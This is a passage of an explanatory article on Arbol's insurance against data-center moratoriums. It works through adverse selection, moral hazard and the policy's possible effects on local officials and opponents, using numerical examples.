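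Robert Hartwig hopes the policy will calm nervous investors, who have reason to worry. S&P Global has warned that moratoriums and cancellations could lead to credit rating downgrades for data centers, according to Insurance Journal's *Data Centers Face Downgrade Risk Amid Local Pushback, S&P Says* (2026). A downgrade normally makes borrowing more expensive, so a policy that prevented one could save a developer more than the premium.

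Hartwig also expects a slow rollout, and tailoring each policy to its location makes pricing harder. An underwriter who spends weeks on one county's zoning code and politics adds that cost to the premium, and an insurer with only ten policies has little diversification. But a slow start would limit the insurer's losses while it learns whether its estimates are accurate. Both of Hartwig's points are expert opinion from launch day, before anyone could have seen how lenders responded.

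### Adverse selection

Those who know they face high risk tend to buy the most insurance, which is called adverse selection. A developer often knows more than its insurer about local politics. Its lawyers talk to county staff, its public relations firm reads the neighborhood Facebook groups, and a friendly commissioner may warn it that a colleague is about to change sides.

Suppose 100 developers each ask for a $20 million policy. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of a payout and 20 have a 30% chance, but the insurer can't tell which is which. The average chance is 10%, so it charges everyone $2 million. The safer developers' expected payout is only $1 million, so many will decline. If all 80 do, the insurer collects $40 million from the other 20 and expects to pay them $120 million. A $6 million premium would cover those claims but keep the safer developers away.

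Arbol refuses to sell cover in places with active moratoriums, but this does not rule out a county that is due to vote on one next week. An insurer could also start the cover 60 days after the sale, exclude any moratorium already on a public agenda, and require the developer to disclose what it has heard from officials. A developer that lied could then lose its cover. Arbol may already use some of these protections.

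The insurer can also reduce the developer's advantage by doing its own research. Local governments publish agendas and minutes, and Bommarito's survey showed that a language model can search thousands of such documents. Arbol advertises its use of AI in underwriting, so it could do something similar, though it would still miss what officials say in private.

Lenders could do more than any of this by requiring every borrower to buy the policy. Safe developers would then have to buy it along with risky ones, which would keep the average premium lower. Mortgage lenders require home insurance in the same way. But a bank that lends only to projects with all their permits has little reason to require moratorium cover.

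Early demand is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it. Jha says customers lined up after Arbol began approaching them in September, when data centers were becoming a major campaign issue. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that candidates and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television ads featuring data centers. Developers who expected trouble had reason to ask for a quote, but so did cautious developers who had only read the news.

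The exclusion also shrinks Arbol's market. If Arbol treats Texas as a place with an active moratorium, it can't sell to developers of 23% of planned US capacity. As more governors act, Arbol will have fewer places to sell in. Developers in the remaining places will have more reason to worry, but Arbol will soon have to turn away those who most want the policy.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured parties to do less to prevent the event they insured against. A developer can reduce the noise, water use and secrecy that turn residents against it, but quieter cooling equipment and months of public meetings cost money.

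Suppose such measures cost $3 million and cut the chance of a long moratorium from 20% to 10%. If a long moratorium would cost an uninsured developer $40 million, the measures save it an average of $4 million and are worth paying for. A $20 million policy reduces the developer's loss to $20 million, so the measures save it an average of only $2 million and it has a financial reason to skip them.

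The effect is weaker when the payout is small compared with the loss. If a moratorium would cost the developer $60 million and the policy pays $20 million, the developer still bears $40 million, and the measures are still worth their cost. The developer also has reason to avoid a halt because it could lose tenants and damage its reputation. The waiting period weakens the effect too, because the developer gets nothing for a short moratorium.

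The danger is greatest when the payout exceeds the loss. A developer that has spent little on a site and would lose $5 million from a moratorium makes a $15 million profit if one occurs. If it also expects the county to refuse its project, it would much prefer the moratorium. It might stop answering residents' questions, or let an unpopular plan go forward at the worst time. An insurer can avoid this by keeping the payout well below the developer's likely loss, or by requiring proof that the loss is at least as large as the payout.

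Insurers can also charge lower premiums to developers who work to win consent. In the example with a $40 million loss, the measures to win consent reduce the insurer's expected cost by $2 million, which is 10% of the $20 million payout. If the insurer takes $2 million off the premium, the developer saves $4 million in total and has the same incentive as it would without insurance. Fire insurers offer discounts for sprinklers for the same reason.

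To offer such a discount, an insurer has to check that the developer did the work and know how much it reduces the risk. Sprinklers are easy to inspect, and insurers have records of thousands of fires. It is much harder to measure how much a public meeting or a smaller building reduces the chance that a county votes for a moratorium. Arbol considers a region's water, power and political history, along with "specific project exposures," but it has not said that it charges less for good community relations.

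Moral hazard probably matters little for statewide halts. No single developer could have prevented New York's order by holding more meetings, so insurance would hardly have changed what developers did. Moral hazard matters more in a county where the controversy is about a single project, as in DeKalb County, Georgia. These conclusions rest on economic reasoning about incentives, because the policy is too new for anyone to have compared how insured and uninsured developers behave.

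### Officials and opponents who know about the policy

A commissioner who knows that a developer has insurance might find it easier to vote for a moratorium, because the developer will receive $20 million and may be less likely to sue. Insurance could also weaken a developer's request for an exemption. Some moratoriums allow exceptions for hardship, and a developer about to collect a large payout would have trouble claiming hardship.

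Opponents could use the policy in their campaigns. They might tell officials that a halt would do the developer no real harm, or argue that a company buys moratorium insurance only if it expects people to hate its project. If residents are already angry about confidentiality agreements, discovering a secret insurance policy could make them angrier.

Kidnap insurance has a more serious version of this problem. Its policies commonly require customers to keep the cover secret, because kidnappers who knew about it could demand more money. County officials don't receive any of a moratorium payout, so they have much less reason to act on knowing that a developer is insured. They also answer to voters, who care more about their water and electricity bills than about the developer's finances. Any effect of the insurance on officials' decisions is therefore likely to be small, and largest where the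 vote is close.

A confidentiality clause could reduce the effect further, although a lender, a tenant or a lawsuit might still reveal the policy. Insurers could also influence votes. An insurer with $200 million of cover in a single state would have good reason to lobby the governor against a moratorium, or to pay for a lawsuit to end one before the waiting period was over.
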